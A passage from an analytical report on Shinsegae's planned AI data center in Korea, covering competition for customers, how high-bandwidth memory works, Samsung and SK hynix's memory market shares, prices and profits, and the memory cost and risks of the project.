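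Companies will most likely build a good part of the 8.4 gigawatts, but later than planned, and prioritize sites with a large customer such as AWS. Overall demand for computing could then grow quickly without helping Shinsegae much, because Shinsegae wants to sell to Korean companies and government agencies. Naver, Samsung SDS and the National AI Computing Center will compete for many of the same customers, and all three should have GPUs running before Shinsegae's first phase opens.

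Shinsegae would be vulnerable if these competitors had GPUs to spare. An idle GPU costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one, so the competitors would have good reason to cut prices. On the earlier assumptions, Shinsegae's data center would take in 1.65 trillion won a year at $2 an hour. At $1.60 it would take in 1.32 trillion won and have 770 billion left after spending 550 billion on electricity, staff and repairs. That is 140 billion less than the yearly payment of 910 billion on a ten-year loan of 7 trillion won.

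Shinsegae's late start has one advantage. The group will be able to see how quickly customers fill the centers at Ulsan, Sejong and Donghae in 2027 and 2028, and what they pay, before it has to order most of its GPUs.

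## Samsung and SK hynix as suppliers of memory chips

The GPUs in Shinsegae's data center would come with memory mounted beside them, and Samsung Electronics or SK hynix would probably have made most of it. The two companies profit from AI data centers anywhere, and their high memory prices would add to the cost of Shinsegae's project.

### How high-bandwidth memory works

DRAM chips hold the data a computer is working on. In an ordinary server, they sit on modules several centimeters from the processor. A DDR5 module, the current standard, has 64 data connections, and adding many more is hard because each needs its own wire across the circuit board.

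High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets around this by stacking DRAM chips. Manufacturers grind the chips very thin, stack 8, 12 or 16 of them, and join them with thousands of vertical connections that run through the silicon. A chip at the bottom of the stack, called the *base die*, manages the traffic and links the memory to the GPU. The stack and the GPU sit side by side on a slab of silicon with much finer wires than a circuit board, which leaves room for 1,024 data connections per stack in HBM3E and 2,048 in the newer HBM4.

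The speed of a stack is the number of connections times the speed of each one, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes:

| Memory | Data connections | Gigabits per second on each | Gigabytes per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DDR5 module | 64 | 6.4 | 51 |
| One HBM3E stack | 1,024 | 9.6 | about 1,230 |
| One Samsung HBM4 stack | 2,048 | 11.7 | about 3,000 |

The HBM speeds per connection come from *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026), which describes Samsung's HBM4 as 22 percent faster than the fastest HBM3E. That figure compares single connections, and HBM4 has twice as many per stack, so the whole stack is about 2.4 times as fast.

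Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, including the GB300s that Reflection AI rents from SpaceX, have 288 gigabytes of HBM3E memory in eight stacks. The newer Rubin GPUs have the same amount of memory but use HBM4. Blackwell Ultra can read about 8,000 gigabytes per second from its memory and Rubin about 22,000.

These speeds matter because a GPU can calculate much faster than its memory can supply numbers. For each token, the GPU has to fetch Beam's 23 billion active parameters from memory, or 46 gigabytes at two bytes each. Blackwell Ultra performs roughly 2.5 quadrillion operations per second at that precision, so for one token

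fetching the weights: 46 GB / 8,000 GB per second ≈ 5.8 milliseconds

arithmetic: 46 billion operations / 2.5 quadrillion per second ≈ 0.02 milliseconds.

The GPU would spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting. It could write at most about 170 tokens a second for one user, whereas Rubin's faster memory would raise the limit to almost 480. (Beam is too large for a single GPU, so several would share the fetching, but the ratio between the two times would stay about the same.)

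A GPU spends less time per user fetching the model's weights from memory when it answers many users at once, because it can use each weight it fetches for all of them. The saving is smaller in a mixture-of-experts model like Beam, since different users' tokens need different experts. The GPU's memory must also hold intermediate results from every conversation, which limits how many users it can serve at once. More and faster memory therefore lets the owner sell more output from the same GPU.

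### SK hynix's lead and Samsung's recovery

Three companies make almost all HBM: SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron. SK hynix became Nvidia's main supplier early in the AI boom, while Samsung struggled to pass Nvidia's quality tests. In the first quarter of 2025, Samsung lost first place in the whole DRAM market because of its difficulties with HBM, as 권 (2026) recalled in *삼성전자 D램 시장 점유율 '38%'…1위 수성*. SK hynix held first place for three quarters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Maintains Top DRAM Market Share for Third Consecutive Quarter*.

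Samsung's recovery came from both HBM and ordinary DRAM. By October 2025 it was supplying HBM3E to Nvidia and sending customers samples of HBM4 (Financial News' *"Thank You, Memory" Samsung Electronics Achieves Highest-Ever Quarterly Revenue* (2025)). Meanwhile, ordinary DRAM prices began to rise faster than HBM prices, which helped Samsung because it depended less on HBM than SK hynix did. Samsung regained first place in DRAM in the last quarter of 2025, with 36 percent of revenue, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

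The research firm TrendForce had predicted this reversal that October, when it expected DDR5 to be more profitable than HBM3E in 2026 (TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025)). Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reported that HBM made up a larger share of SK hynix's shipments than of its rivals' in the second quarter of 2026, which held back SK hynix's average price.

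Samsung took a technical risk with HBM4 by building the stacks from a newer generation of DRAM than its competitors used at first and making the base die in its own contract chip factory. A new DRAM process usually yields more faulty chips. Samsung began commercial shipments in February 2026. SK hynix had trouble with the timing of HBM4's data signals, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter.

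The latest figures for both markets are as follows:

| Company | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | Share of DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | Share of HBM revenue, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $72.8 billion | 37.8% | 33% |
| SK hynix | $55.3 billion | 28.7% | 50% |
| Micron | $39.8 billion | 20.6% | 18% |

The DRAM figures are from TrendForce, as 박 (2026) reported them in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. The HBM shares are from Counterpoint, another research firm, and add up to 101 percent because of rounding. A year earlier, SK hynix had 64 percent of HBM revenue and Samsung had 15 percent.

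Samsung may already have passed SK hynix in HBM as well. The American investment firm Bernstein put Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, up 33 percent from the second quarter, and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, up 11 percent, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein estimated these figures from export statistics for the provinces where the two companies make HBM.

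However, the result depends on the starting point. Bernstein's growth rates imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK hynix, which is nearly a tie. Counterpoint had SK hynix half as large again as Samsung in that quarter. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares gives

Samsung: 33 × 1.33 ≈ 44

SK hynix: 50 × 1.11 ≈ 56,

so SK hynix would still be well ahead. Samsung's own statement is more modest than Bernstein's estimate. It said in October that its share of HBM seemed to have reached its share of DRAM, which is about 38 percent. If Micron kept its 18 percent, that would leave 44 percent for SK hynix.

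SK hynix probably still had a small lead in the third quarter. Counterpoint expects Samsung to lead in 2027. The Swiss bank UBS forecasts shares of 41 percent for Samsung and 39 percent for SK hynix that year, measured by the amount of memory shipped, but that gap is too small to predict which company will lead.

### Prices, profits and supply

DRAM revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $41.4 billion a year earlier (TrendForce, *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025). Counterpoint attributes the growth mainly to higher prices, since shipments rose only about 4 percent. DRAM sold for an average of $1.90 per gigabit (박, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, 2026).

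The profits are enormous:

| Q3 2026 | Revenue (trillion won) | Operating profit (trillion won) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics, whole company | 195.3 | 107.4 | 55% |
| Samsung's chip division | 147.1 | 106.5 | 72% |
| SK hynix | 104.6 | 83.3 | 80% |

Samsung's figures are from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026), and SK hynix's are from Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, SK hynix earns as much every nine hours as E-mart did in all of 2025, and 11 days of its operating profit would cover the press estimate of the cost of Shinsegae's data center.

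High memory prices also hurt Samsung itself and contributed to a combined loss of 600 billion won in its phone and network businesses in the same quarter (Baburajan (2026), in *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion*).

Prices are still rising, though more slowly. TrendForce had forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026. For the fourth quarter, it expects a rise of 10 to 15 percent, or 15 to 20 percent with HBM included. Long-term contracts now cap the price of about half of what customers buy, and phone and PC makers can't afford much more.

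HBM is effectively sold out for 2027. Samsung said on 29 October that it had agreed prices for all the HBM it can supply that year and that customers kept asking for more (권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속*). The two companies have committed much, but not all, of their total memory output. Samsung plans to put 60 to 70 percent of its capacity under long-term contracts, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다[종합]*. SK hynix has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

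SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, but it is negotiating five-year contracts and so has an incentive to tell customers this. Counterpoint supports the forecast only for a shorter period. It expects prices to stay strong in 2027 because most of the large new factories won't start production until 2028 (凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026)).

### The OpenAI agreements of October 2025

On 1 October 2025, Samsung and SK announced in Seoul that they would join Stargate, OpenAI's program to build giant AI data centers. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory. OpenAI gave a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. Each wafer is a silicon disc that manufacturers cut into hundreds of chips. The press estimated at the time that the target equaled about 40 percent of the world's DRAM capacity.

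The announcement also covered data centers in Korea. SK Telecom was to explore building one with OpenAI in the southwest, and Samsung's IT services, construction and shipbuilding companies were to look at others, including floating ones.

These letters of intent are probably no more binding than Shinsegae's memorandum. The 900,000 wafers were a production target, not an order with a price and a delivery date. Samsung and SK hynix announced third-quarter results in October 2026, but the reports by Xinhua and Nam include no mention of deliveries to OpenAI or progress toward the target. SK hynix has signed long-term contracts with 14 large customers, including cloud companies. OpenAI could be one of them, or it could be buying indirectly through Nvidia and the cloud companies whose computers it rents.

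Whether OpenAI kept to the plan has mattered little to the memory makers, because other customers have been willing to buy everything they could make at several times the October 2025 price. Shinsegae is in a weaker position because it would have no other partners waiting if its agreement with Reflection AI fell through.

### The memory in a 250-megawatt site

The middle estimate for Shinsegae's data center is 96,000 GPUs. At 288 gigabytes each, they would carry

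96,000 × 288 GB ≈ 27.6 million gigabytes of HBM.

Across the full range of 60,000 to 170,000 GPUs, the total would be 17 to 49 million gigabytes.

The ordinary processors in the same racks need memory too, and they need more of it. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each of these processors has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation, according to Counterpoint. There is one for every two GPUs, so the site would need

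48,000 × 1,500 GB = 72 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

Counterpoint's figures of about $200 billion in revenue and $1.90 per gigabit imply that manufacturers worldwide sold some 105 billion gigabits, or 13 billion gigabytes, in the third quarter. At that rate, they would sell about 53 billion gigabytes a year.

HBM output is harder to estimate. If Bernstein's numbers for the two Korean companies are right and Micron's share stayed at 18 percent, HBM brought in about $20 billion in the quarter. If it sold for the average DRAM price of $15.20 per gigabyte, manufacturers made about 1.3 billion gigabytes, an annual rate of 5.2 billion.

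| | Needed for the site (million GB) | Share of a year's output | Cost at $15.20 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 27.6 | 0.5% of HBM | $0.4 billion |
| Ordinary DRAM | 72 | 0.15% of ordinary DRAM | $1.1 billion |
| Total | 99.6 | 0.2% of all DRAM | $1.5 billion |

If HBM costs twice the average, yearly output is half as large and the site would need 1 percent of it. Either way, the world's HBM makers could supply the data center with two to four days of output, even though the project would strain E-mart's finances for years. The GPUs of 2030 will probably carry more memory than today's, but the factories will also be making more.

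The memory's cost matters more to Shinsegae than its quantity. At 1,400 won to the dollar, the memory comes to 2.1 trillion won, nearly a third of the 6.7 trillion assumed earlier for the GPUs and their racks. If memory prices doubled and suppliers passed on the whole increase, the project would cost another 2.1 trillion won. If prices halved, it could save about 1.1 trillion, more than three times E-mart's operating profit in 2025. Nvidia might absorb part of an increase, since it also has high margins, but it would have little reason to do so for a small customer.

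Even these figures may be too low, because they leave out storage, and an AI cloud needs plenty of it for training data and customers' files. TrendForce estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027 (TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026)). The share should be lower at Shinsegae's site, because cloud companies also buy many ordinary servers and storage drives, which contain a lot of memory and no GPUs.

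### Selling to every site or filling one

If Samsung and SK hynix supplied the site in proportion to their shares of the DRAM market, they would earn about $1 billion from it, less than one day of their combined DRAM revenue. If Shinsegae never built the data center, the two companies could sell the same chips to GS, Naver, or a cloud company in Texas. Samsung SDS and SK Group are building data centers in Korea, but the memory makers don't depend on those either.

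Samsung and SK hynix are also paid soon after they deliver their memory chips, whether or not anyone later rents the GPUs beside them. Shinsegae's joint venture, by contrast, would have to buy the equipment first and recover the cost from customers over several years.

*SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026) reports that SK hynix had 98.7 trillion won more in cash than in debt at the end of September. The company can pay for a new factory without the loans that Shinsegae would need.

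Building in Korea would not make memory cheaper for Shinsegae. Nvidia buys the HBM itself, and most stacks go to Taiwan, where a contractor mounts them beside the GPUs. Even a stack made an hour's drive from the data center would probably return in a finished server, at the price everyone else pays. Shinsegae's family connection to Samsung doesn't change this, because Samsung would be selling to Nvidia.

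Expensive memory helps data center owners in one way, by raising the cost of new sites, which limits competition and supports the rent on GPUs already in use. SK and Naver should gain from this if they buy most of their equipment before Shinsegae does. Shinsegae would gain only after it had paid for its own equipment.

### What could go wrong for the memory makers

The memory business has always swung between shortage and glut. SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won as recently as 2023. When prices are high, every manufacturer builds factories, which take years to finish and tend to open at about the same time. A finished factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, so its owner keeps producing as prices fall, which lowers them further.

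SK hynix's third-quarter results show roughly how much it could lose if memory prices fell. Its costs were 21.3 trillion won. If prices had been half as high, with the same costs and shipments, revenue would have been 52.3 trillion won and operating profit would have been 63 percent lower, at 31 trillion won. Prices would have to drop by 80 percent to eliminate the profit. DRAM revenue has more than quadrupled in a year, mainly because of higher prices, so a return to 2025 prices would be most of that drop.

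SK hynix expects its M15X plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 and plans to invest much more in 2027. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT raised its share of DRAM revenue from 5 to 9 percent in a year, although its share fell by one percentage point between the second and third quarters. Its gross margin of almost 90 percent in the third quarter gives it money to expand, but it has little presence in HBM. Son In-jun, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, told 권 that investors should focus less on Samsung's record profit than on whether the boom can last beyond 2028.

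Long-term contracts, which typically run five years at SK hynix, should soften a downturn. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* suggests that they could reduce the industry's usual swings. But they offer less protection if AI companies cut their spending sharply, because a customer that no longer needs the chips will try to renegotiate, and a supplier may not want to sue one of its largest buyers. HBM4 sales also depend on Nvidia's schedule for Rubin, which has already changed.

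Shinsegae would probably order most of its GPUs in 2029 or later, after the new factories open. If the factories bring memory prices down, the group will benefit from having waited. But if prices fall because demand for AI has weakened, Shinsegae will save on memory but struggle to rent out the GPUs.
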